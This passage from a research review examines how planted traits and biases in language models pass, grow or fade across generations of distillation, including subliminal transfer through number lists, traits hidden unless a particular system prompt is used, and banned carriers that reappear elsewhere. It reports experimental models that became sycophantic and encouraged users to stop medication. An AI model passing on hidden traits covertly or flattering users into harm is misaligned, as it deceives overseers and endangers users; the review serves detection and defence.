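LASR Labs saw the same kind of miss between different models. After the strictest filtering, students of the teacher that loved Catholicism often preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and students of the pro-Stalin teacher often named Lenin. Some students of the teacher that loved the United Kingdom came to like Ireland. The researchers didn't count any of these answers as successes, so their figures understate how much the students picked up from their teachers.

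## Do traits grow, hold or fade over several generations?

Most experiments on inherited traits stop at the first student. The few that continue suggest that a planted trait usually holds steady or fades when every generation starts from the same base model. Planted traits grew reliably in only one kind of set-up, where researchers kept training the same weights and rewarded each new model for differing from the original. However, biases that a base model already had have grown in several chains, including some where each generation started again from the base model.

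### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues worked with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and planted one trait at a time. They tried sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, a mystical tone they call bliss, and a superstitious optimism they call lucky. In one training example for the lucky trait, the answer to a user who is short of time ends, "Your golden thread will guide you through." The main experiments followed a simple loop:

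1. Fine-tune the initial model on a small set of examples that show the trait. This produces the seed model.
2. Have the seed model answer everyday questions about work, health and personal problems.
3. Train a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers, have it answer more questions, and repeat.

No filter removed the trait from the answers, so each generation could read it openly. GPT-4o-mini scored every model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If $s(M)$ is a model's average trait score, a chain counted as amplifying when

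$$\max_{j \ge 4}\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15.$$

So the trait had to score at least 15 points above the seed model in some generation from the fourth on. This definition is generous because a single spike is enough, but a chain whose seed model scores above 85 can't meet it.

Chains that passed on only a few dozen answers per generation were unpredictable. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation, the lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B, but with 26 seed examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth generation. Larger datasets made the chains steadier. At 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in a longer test it lasted 20 generations without growing.

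The researchers had models write free-form documents from openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", to imitate how older models' text ends up in the training data of new base models. They tested three of the traits in four models. The trait grew in 12 of 270 chains: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew in some chains with 30 documents per generation, but held or faded with 50. Developers use far more text, so accidental growth looks unlikely, though nobody has run such a chain at the scale of real pretraining.

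### Growth that seldom repeats

When a trait did grow in a chain that passed on answers, Roe and colleagues tried to reproduce the growth with new random seeds. Some reruns kept the original seed model and changed only the later generations. Others retrained the seed model too. The table gives the number of reruns in which the trait grew again:

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
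| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, same weights throughout | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column makes growth look rarer than it is, because a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait at all, leaving later generations nothing to amplify. In the calibration for hopelessness, 14 seed examples barely produced the trait, 16 brought it above 40 on the trait scale, and 18 brought it above 80. When the hopelessness experiment was rerun with the original seed model, growth returned two times out of three, so it isn't always due to luck in the later steps.

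As traits grew, the models' answers usually deteriorated. The lucky model reached nearly the highest possible trait score, but by then its answers were mostly strings of emojis. Hopeless Llama models kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because a developer would be unlikely to release such a model. Their sycophancy results weaken that argument. The most sycophantic models fell into stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they encouraged users who planned to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A developer may be more likely to release a model that pleases users than one that produces gibberish.

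### Preference training and continued weights

Developers also train models on comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

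where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model at the start of the round, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how tightly the loss ties the model to its starting point. Imitation has a natural stopping point, because its loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The DPO loss keeps falling for as long as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

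Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and each round continued training from the latest weights. This imitates a company whose users always like its newest model best. Bliss grew strongly in Qwen3-4B, lucky grew or held in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew at all. The judge still found most answers coherent, though the sentences became much shorter. The models' choice of next words also widened as the trait grew, so they weren't getting stuck on one phrase. When every round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. It returned only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second round.

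A simplified calculation with invented numbers suggests why it matters both that the model learns from a difference between answers and that training continues on the latest weights. Suppose the latest model scores 10 points above the original on some trait, and each round of DPO moves the model being trained by half the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If training continues on the latest weights, the next three models score 15, 22.5 and 33.8 points above the original. If every round restarts from the original, they score 5, 2.5 and 1.3 points above it. If a model only imitates its own answers, it has no difference to learn from and stays at 10 on average.

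Two further tests fit the last case. Roe and colleagues let Qwen3-4B train repeatedly on its own documents, without restarts or preference pairs, and saw no significant growth. In the rerun table, hopelessness grew about as often with continued weights as with restarts. These results suggest that amplification requires a steady push away from the original model as well as continued training, which the paper's summary treats as the main cause. A variant also supports the need for a steady push, since traits still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, which also tended to show less of the trait.

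In these experiments, the newest model's answer counted as better by design, and nobody compared the answers. The result shows what would happen if the latest model's answer were always preferred, but not how often real users would favour a growing trait.

### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether a preference for owls would pass from model to model through data that never mention owls. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short exchanges in which every answer praised owls, then had this teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter kept only the lists made up entirely of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on every list that passed, whereas Cloud's experiments used a fixed 10,000. That copy then wrote 30,000 answers of its own to train the next copy, and the process continued for ten generations.

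The researchers measured the trait in two ways. They asked each model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. They also built a probe, which measures how far a model's internal activations have moved in the direction of an owl-loving teacher. If $h(M, q)$ is the activation of model $M$ at the end of question $q$, teacher $r$ has moved from the original model by

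$$d_r = \mathbb{E}_q\big[h(\text{teacher}_r, q) - h(\text{original}, q)\big].$$

To score a lineage, the researchers added the vectors of the *other* two lineages' teachers and scaled the sum to length one. With this direction $\hat{v}$, a model's probe score is

$$\pi(M, q) = \hat{v} \cdot \big[h(M, q) - h(\text{original}, q)\big].$$

Using the other teachers keeps the probe from picking up quirks of the lineage it is measuring. At the 24th of the model's 28 layers, the teachers scored about 160. A student with a score of 92 would therefore have kept about 0.575 of its teacher's shift, which was the average in the tenth generation:

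| Lineage | Teacher's lists that passed the filter | Owl answers, generation 1 | Owl answers, generation 10 | Probe, generation 1 | Probe, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 65.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0.730 | 0.581 |
| Seed 2 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 0.798 | 0.582 |
| Seed 7 | 86.7% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 0.709 | 0.562 |
| Average | – | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0.746 | 0.575 |

All three teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while the original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. The biggest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from praise of owls to numbers. After that, the trait faded slowly, and the fading slowed in later generations. The owl rate kept about 86% of its value at each step over the first few student generations and about 93% over the last five. For the probe, the figures were 95.5% and 98.5%.

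Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference is heading for zero. A curve that levels off fits the owl rates slightly better than one that falls to zero, but these rates are noisy. The probe scores follow a power law closely and show no sign of levelling off. If that law held, the probe score would fall by only about 7% each time the number of generations doubled, and would still be 45% of the teacher's after a hundred generations, though that is a long way to extrapolate from ten.

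The three lineages aren't a random sample either. Vo and colleagues had fixed seed 0 in advance, but chose seeds 2 and 7 because few of their teachers' lists failed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls in every test answer. The teacher with the lowest share answered mostly in words and left its first student only 444 usable lists. That student didn't pick up the preference. Still, the unselected lineage, seed 0, ended up close to the other two, so selection probably affects how often a lineage starts more than how fast it fades.

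A further test confirms that the amount of data matters. Students trained on 444 of seed 0's lists mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of them. These figures come from a different set of questions, on which the original model mentioned owls 2.5% of the time.

### Silent without the system prompt

All these students trained and took the main test under Qwen's default system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned an owl. The probe still gave a positive score on all 20 questions:

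| System prompt in the test | Owl answers, teachers | Owl answers, generation 10 | Probe score of generation 10, relative to the default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100% | 21.1% | 1.00 |
| Empty | 80.0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT's | 97.2% | 1.7% | 0.67 |

Even the first students mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers with the empty prompt, so the length of the chain doesn't explain why the trait rarely appears there. Nief and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the prompt in their single-step experiments. A developer who tested only without a system prompt would have missed the trait in nearly every answer from the start, even though each student passed it to the next.

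To test whether the internal shift could still make a model mention owls, Vo and colleagues turned it into a steering vector. They took the average difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations at layer 26 while it wrote answers. At the highest strength in the main comparison, the original model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers under the default prompt and 18.9% under the empty one. A vector made the same way from a student in a lineage without the trait produced no mentions of owls.

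The vector was nearly as large as the activations, so this was a strong intervention. It shows that the student's shift is enough to produce owls, but not that the student uses it this way. The researchers had measured the shift under the default prompt, where the student does express the trait, so they did not show that its weaker shift under the empty prompt could have the same effect.

A positive probe score also doesn't prove that a model has a hidden preference. The students of the teacher that answered mostly in words never took up the trait, yet they scored 15–18% of their teacher's value under the default prompt. Steering with the last of these students had no effect either. A high probe score together with successful steering is the most persuasive evidence, but a developer would rarely have both, because building this probe requires teachers known to have the trait.

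### Biases the models already had

The owl preference and the lucky tone were new to the models that received them. Researchers who studied biases already present in a model found that those biases grew more.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked political slant in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They first trained it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article by repeatedly continuing short passages of the original, and the next generation trained on the results. A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any of this training, 53.7% after training on the balanced set, and 67.6% at the peak in the sixth generation. The centrist share stayed at around 35%, so almost all of the growth was matched by a fall in the left-leaning share.

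Wang and colleagues started another chain from centrist articles only. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even though each generation also trained on some of the real articles. In the first chain, the text had become largely incoherent by the tenth generation, so the classifier's labels for the later generations are somewhat doubtful. But mixing in real articles preserved the writing quality in the centrist chain, and the slant still grew. In the version published in 2025, Wang and colleagues add simulations in which a bias grows without any sampling error.

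In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) directly compared restarts with continued training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on short biographies of people in 28 occupations, had it write new ones, and repeated this for five rounds. The model either continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens or wrote one after seeing three real examples. To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between two possible occupations for the subject of a real biography. The gap is the squared difference between its success rates for men and women in the same occupation, averaged over all occupations, so a higher gap means more unequal treatment. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

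| Training | Gap at the start | After round 1 | Highest | After round 5 | MMLU, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 42.1% to 39.1% |
| Restarts, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 42.1% to 37.3% |
| Continued, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 42.1% to 32.1% |
| Continued, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 42.1% to 24.6% |

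Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continued training amplifies bias more strongly and steadily than restarts do. Their evidence is mixed. With real openings, the gap ended slightly higher under continued training. With three examples, it rose and then fell back to where it had started, by which time the model did no better than chance on MMLU. With restarts, most of the increase came in the first round, and one of the two chains showed little trend afterwards. A second benchmark, which measures gender stereotypes by the probability the model assigns to them, supports their conclusion more clearly. With real openings, its bias score rose from 0.51 to 1.02 under continued training but reached only 0.66 with restarts.

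### Models that train on each other

Real lineages also cross, because new models learn from web pages written by several older ones. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, built a small version with two models. One started with a private set of science questions and the other with school mathematics problems, and both also trained on the same books. In every generation, each model was updated on a mixture of its original data and text that both models had written. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B over 15 generations, where a lower loss is better:

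| Measure | No generated text | Half generated text | Only generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 to 4.2 | 3.7 to 3.0 | 3.7 to 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Similarity of the two models' science answers | 0.73 to 0.70 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.86 |
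| Similarity of their mathematics answers | 0.88 to 0.79 | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

Each model learned something of the other's subject without seeing the other's private data, and their answers became more alike. Some of that similarity arises because two models that can both answer a question tend to give similar answers. Vu and colleagues didn't plant a trait or measure a habit or preference, so their results can't show which model's dispositions would prevail. The results do suggest that comparing a model with its competitors will become a weaker way to spot inherited traits as those competitors learn from the same text.

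### How the chains compare with the theory

Under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem for samplers, a planted trait should fade when every generation restarts from the base model, because the base model seldom shows the trait. Applying the theorem here is an inference, since neither Roe's nor Vo's team measured a prior.

The effect of dataset size also fits the theory. Larger datasets should slow the return to the prior, and in the experiments they kept bliss steady for 20 generations and carried the owl preference past the first student. Small datasets let a chain drift by chance, which may explain why most of the growth that Roe and colleagues saw was hard to repeat. The theory can also account for the slowing decay of the owl preference. The simplest chains lose a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the prior at each step, but a chain with many possible hypotheses can lose some parts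 of the first teacher's influence quickly and others slowly, and the slow parts dominate later on.

Running more generations would be a poor test on its own. With tens of thousands of lists per generation, a trait could seem to level off for longer than anyone is likely to run the chain. A more informative test would start one lineage with a teacher that favours owls and another with a teacher trained never to name an animal that the base model often picks. If the theory applies, the preference for owls should fade, the missing animal should return, and both lineages should end up with the base model's own mix of favourites. If the animal stayed missing, or if small and large datasets led to different end points, that would count against the theory.

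The biases in GPT-2 and in the biographies grew, which maximisers could explain but samplers can't. Ren and colleagues predicted such growth for language models. The temperature used to generate the text may also contribute. Sampling at a temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so any temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even more likely. At a temperature of 0.9, five generations of otherwise perfect copying would turn a 60% to 40% preference for one phrasing over another into about 67% to 33%. Proskurina and colleagues used 0.9, and Wang and colleagues generated text with no randomness at all, while Vo and colleagues generated their number lists at 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This difference could partly explain why the biases grew while the preference for owls faded. Running the same chain at several temperatures would test this.

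Both versions of the theory imply that learners with a shared prior should eventually converge, but Wang's two chains started from the same GPT-2 model and moved towards different slants. Ten generations may have been too few for them to converge. The chains also drew on different articles throughout, as prompts and in one case as training data, which would keep their slants different.

When each round of training continues from the previous round's weights, the prior changes too, so later models aren't drawn back toward the base model. In theory, this preserves a trait on average but doesn't strengthen it, which fits the lack of growth when Qwen3-4B trained on its own documents. On this reading, the preference pairs strengthen the trait, and continuing from the previous weights lets the gains accumulate. The explanation would be less plausible if traits grew just as reliably when the preferred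 and rejected answers both came from the latest model, or when every round restarted from the original model across a wide range of settings.

### Chains without reasoning traces

These chains carried number lists, advice, documents, news articles, biographies and answers to questions, but no reasoning traces. No published study seems to have followed a planted trait through reasoning traces for several generations with restarts. The nearest case is the chemistry student that trained on its own correct traces. Its low rate of backtracking barely changed, but it carried its weights from one stage to the next instead of restarting, and it went through only two further stages.

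It isn't clear which of these materials traces most resemble. They are long and show many habits openly, as the advice in Roe's chains did, so a large collection might preserve a habit for many generations. But in Askin's single-step experiments, much less misalignment passed through mathematics than through everyday prompts, and a loss of that size at every step would end a trait within a few generations. The owl preference, however, weakened far more at its first step than at any later one, so even a good measurement of one student would poorly predict the trait's strength in the tenth.

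## Which filters and checks change what is passed on?

Developers rarely train a student on everything its teacher wrote. DeepSeek kept only correct traces, and NVIDIA removed sessions that showed bad working habits. Each filter affects what is passed on, because the student can learn only from the traces that remain.

Even a mild preference adds up over generations. Suppose a share $p$ of a teacher's traces show some habit, and a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of those traces and a fraction $b$ of the others. The habit's share among the remaining traces, $p'$, is then given by

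$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In an invented example, a filter that keeps 80% of the traces that check their answer and 70% of the rest multiplies the odds of checking by 1.14. If every student otherwise copied its teacher perfectly, ten rounds would raise the share of traces that check from 50% to 79%. A filter for correct answers can have this effect without the developer intending it, if traces with a check are correct slightly more often. A filter that discards traces at random has $a = b$, so on average it doesn't change the share that check.

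### Ten generations with three filters

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared these kinds of filter in chains of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short openings, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on the results. Some chains used all the text and some a random 70% of it. In others, a larger model, Llama-2-13B, scored every passage and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 70%. The scores measured whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

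The main outcome was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank sent a bill to the customer" describe the same kind of event and have the same grammatical pattern. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured a distance in meaning, $d_M$, from who does what to whom, and a distance in form, $d_F$, from the grammatical pattern. Compositionality is the rank correlation between the two:

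$$\sigma = r_S\big(\{d_M(i,j)\},\ \{d_F(i,j)\}\big).$$

Text written by people scored 0.43 on average. The Llama chains scored as follows:

| Generation | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The researchers attribute the rise and fall to two pressures known from experiments with people. Learners favour patterns that are easy to learn, which at first makes a language more systematic. If nobody has to understand the result, the language keeps getting simpler until it loses distinctions that matter. The rise could also have come from the first generations cleaning up messy text. To test this, the researchers started another chain from artificial text that was already fully regular. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The rise was slight,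 but the fall doesn't depend on the starting text.

Random selection failed because it removed good and bad passages in the same proportions. The quality filter removed passages whose meaning a reader couldn't recover, which the researchers call communicative pressure. I think an outside judge may be as important as communication. Llama-2-13B added knowledge that the chain was losing, much as an outside program kept Ren's puzzle chains closer to their original examples. Flan-T5-XL, a judge from another model family, worked almost as well, with a final score of 0.47, so the judge doesn't have to resemble the model it filters.

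The quality filter protected other features of the text less well. In a set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% without the filter and to 71% with it. Models began to write "wringed" for "wrung" within three generations. In the unfiltered chains, constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted nearly nine. Mistral's results were similar throughout. If reasoning traces behave like this text, a filter for correct answers could preserve the ability to solve problems while rarer working habits disappear.

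### Where repeated selection leads

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, worked out what happens if selection continues indefinitely. In their model, a developer selects outputs for training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share, which adds them to later training data. Each side assigns a reward $r(x)$ to an output $x$. It chooses from a pool of $K$ outputs with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, a standard description of noisy preferences called the Bradley–Terry model. One round of selection multiplies the probability of $x$ by

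$$H(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j<K} e^{\,r(Y_j) - r(x)}}\right],$$

where the $Y_j$ are the other outputs in the pool. Take two kinds of output with rewards of 1 and 0, equally common at first, and pools of two. One round raises the favoured kind from 50% to 62%, and five rounds raise it to 93%.

If the developer and the public have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they have none in common, the public can only choose among the developer's favourites. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides disagree, no process of this kind can at once keep what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence and reach the same end from every starting point.

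The theory assumes that models learn their training data perfectly, that preferences never change and that the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total. Real lineages are too short and noisy to reach these limits. The predicted direction of change is still plausible, whether the grader is automatic or human. Researchers disagree about whether narrowing is unavoidable. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies the same kind of retraining under plural preferences and concludes that collapse is avoidable.

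### Real data and model collapse

The decline in Guo's unfiltered chains is an example of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models that train on the output of earlier models. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), several studies have reduced it by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) describes earlier work in which retraining on a mixture of real and generated data kept models close to the real data.

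How much keeping the real data protects a chain of models depends on the assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under standard assumptions, a chain that keeps its real data can avoid collapse even as the proportion of real data falls towards zero. The paper also constructs cases without those assumptions in which the first model is accurate but the second collapses, even though the second trained on all the real data plus an equal amount of generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result in which as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving.

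Carefully selecting training data may also help. In an experiment with image models, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) pooled 42,768 real images with 10,000 generated ones and used a measure of variety to choose 40,000 for training. The resulting model was better than both a model trained on a random 40,000 and the model that generated the images.

Real data seem to protect quality more than they prevent a bias from growing. In Wang's chain of centrist news articles, real articles preserved the quality of the writing, but the slant kept increasing. It is also less clear what would count as real data for reasoning traces. A lineage's oldest traces usually come from its first teacher. Keeping them in every generation's training set would help preserve skill, but it would also reintroduce the first teacher's habits each time, whereas in an ordinary chain they enter only once.

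### Correct traces, and traces that suit the student

Developers most often filter traces by their answers. The perfect-labels experiment showed that such a filter can leave reasoning about cheating in the data. Filtering by answers can also let through a trait that the traces never mention. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) told teacher models to love one of eight animals and had them write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal, then trained student models from the same base model on up to 1,024 of the remaining traces.

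Across five models, the average probability that a student named its teacher's animal as its favourite rose by 3.32 percentage points, compared with a change of −0.17 points for students of a neutral teacher. This is direct evidence that a preference can pass through correct mathematical reasoning, which most work on subliminal learning doesn't test. The effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B gained 13.32 points on average, and its probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57%. The other four models gained between 0.3 and 1.1 points on average.

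A developer who has several correct traces for a problem can also choose the one that suits the student best. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, had a student attempt each problem five times. Whenever it made a mistake, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote five corrections of one wrong attempt, with instructions that depended on whether the student kept giving the same wrong answer. Among the correct ones, the researchers chose the correction with the highest score

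$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|} \log \pi_s(c_i \mid x, p, c_{<i}),$$

where $p$ is the part of the student's attempt that was still right, $c$ is the new text after it, and $W$ is the first eight sentences of that text. The score is high when the student would have been likely to write those sentences itself.

Choosing among correct candidate corrections by scoring only their first eight sentences raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, the student, to 79.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for a random correct candidate. With DeepSeek-Math-7B as the student, the figures were 80.0% and 79.0%. Scoring the whole correction gave Llama 77.3%, because the later steps look likely in any candidate once the error is fixed.

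There is good reason to expect this choice to strengthen the student's own habits. Suppose the teacher opens half its corrections with "Wait", and the other half always scores as more natural for the student. If all five candidates are correct, the chosen one will contain "Wait" only when all five do, which happens 3% of the time. In a lineage, such a filter would pull each generation back towards its base model, on top of the pull that iterated-learning theory already predicts. The tests above compared accuracy, and nobody seems to have measured whether students trained on traces chosen this way keep more of their original habits. Counting a few habits in these students and in those trained on randomly chosen traces would answer the question.

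The evidence on accuracy isn't settled either. Liu's team trained more accurate students by choosing the traces with the most teacher-like sentences than by choosing those closest to the student. But they scored whole traces, and their students were learning long reasoning rather than corrections of their own mistakes.

### Why banning the carrier is not enough

A developer who suspects a particular trait might try to delete whatever carries it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told small Qwen and Llama models to love an animal or feel an emotion, then had them continue wordless lists, such as lists of numbers or punctuation. They looked for characters that appeared in a given position more often than in a neutral model's lists.

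A slug-loving teacher, for example, wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When the researchers banned that, it wrote too many 3s in third place. When they banned those too, it wrote too many 8s there. Of 131 combinations of model, trait and format with a detectable excess, 102 developed a new excess after the first ban. None of the 24 runs with neutral prompts did.

The mathematics of a ban explains part of the effect. If $A$ is the set of tokens still allowed, the new probability of a token $v$ in $A$ is

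$$p_A(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)}.$$

Banning a token raises the probabilities of all the allowed tokens by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. A teacher whose trait makes it favour 3 over 4 still does so when 8 is banned. Each replaced digit also changes the text that follows, which creates new places where the trait can appear. The direction that represents the trait inside the model hardly changed, and its cosine similarity with the original direction stayed around 0.98.

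The favoured numbers aren't entirely arbitrary. Teachers with a preference for large, fast animals tended to write more high numbers, with correlations of about 0.5 for both weight and speed. When the researchers banned digits, a teacher with a preference for snails wrote "snail". When they also banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the word's first three letters, it wrote "snoo" and "snill".

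To see what students learn after a ban, Kim and Choi trained pairs of students, one on a raven-loving teacher's numbers and one on a snail-loving teacher's. Transfer is the difference between the two students in how strongly they favour the word "raven" over "snail":

| Change to the number lists | Transfer that remained | Difference in character frequencies that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Four features banned | 64% | – |
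| Fourteen features banned | 26% | 81% |
| Average first digit made equal | 104% | – |

The wider ban worked to a considerable extent, even though the lists still looked almost as different as before. Making the lists look alike on an obvious measure had no effect. A developer therefore can't use the most visible differences to judge how much of a trait is left.

While the teacher wrote, the researchers also replaced the output of about 1% of its attention heads with the neutral model's. This cut transfer by 46–52% compared with replacing random heads, though the uncertainty is large. The method requires access to the teacher's internal workings and a neutral version to copy from. It may not require knowing the trait, since the researchers chose the heads behind the 46% reduction using prompts about size, not about either animal.

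The student results come from one pair of animals, one format and one model, and the effects were tiny. In the runs with a reported baseline, the full transfer was at most 0.036 in log-probability, which shifts the odds between the two names by less than 4%. The relocation also depends on how the teacher got its trait. Teachers fine-tuned on sentences about a favourite animal showed no chain of excesses in the lists. Their training had mainly raised the probability of the first piece of the animal's name, and banning that piece blocked that route.

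A model that scores text can itself pass on traits, as the judge did in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. This is a reason to use a filter judge from a different model family, although the study also found that transfer varied between pairs of traits even in favourable conditions.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

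Bans require a suspect. Hu and colleagues instead search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. If a teacher wrote its answers under a prompt $s^*$, the expected loss of the same model under some other prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathrm{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

The divergence is zero only when the two prompts have the same effect, so in principle the teacher's own prompt explains the data best. The researchers can't try every possible text, so they first put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and train them to predict the data, without changing the model's weights. Then they ask the model to write out its system prompt. They build the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of the data.

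Their prompts nearly always named the right animal and closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between no prompt and the true one. None of seven standard prompt-search methods ever named the animal. In one of these methods, GPT-5.4-mini read the lists and suggested prompts, roughly as a careful human reader would.

The method also worked on preference data selected to make models flattering or malicious, even when the student and the model that selected the data were unrelated. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that described the trait well enough for another model to predict the change in behaviour. Prompts recovered from random preference data almost never allowed this prediction. The recovered prompts can also contain made-up details. One about flattery included a digression about carbohydrates, so relying on a single run could lead a developer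 to look for a trait that isn't there.

All these datasets were built to carry a trait. A single prompt can also describe only a dataset's most prominent features. For reasoning traces, the prompt might well be "solve problems carefully and check your work", which would leave out a faint political preference. Nobody appears to have tried the method on long traces.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the students' weights. They train copies of one base model on several datasets by the same teacher. The skills in those datasets differ, but a trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, they estimate the trait's direction as

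$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

In the simplest case, this divides each average by its variance. A skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 25 gets 0.4, while a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets 100. The researchers then subtract some multiple of this direction from a student's weights.

They tested this with ten datasets from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a favorite animal, including two datasets of reasoning traces. For each student, they estimated the direction from the other nine datasets. Subtracting a suitable amount of it removed the preference with little or no loss in task performance. Subtracting several times too much made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer would be able to see what the trait was.

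The procedure returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. A good habit that every dataset teaches would look just like a trait, and in reasoning traces, checking the answer could be such a habit. All ten teachers had the same system prompt, and all the students used LoRA at rank 8. Egan and colleagues haven't tested traits that appear only under some conditions.

### Testing the student

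Questioning the student directly is simpler, but the result depends on the prompt. For the two datasets of reasoning traces, Egan and colleagues found little sign of the preference when they asked ordinary questions about favourite animals, but it showed more strongly when they added an instruction to reason, as in training. Nief's and Vo's students depended on the system prompt in the same way. Developers should therefore test with the exact format of the training data as well as the prompts users will send. Vo's internal probe could find a shift that the answers didn't show, but only for a known trait.

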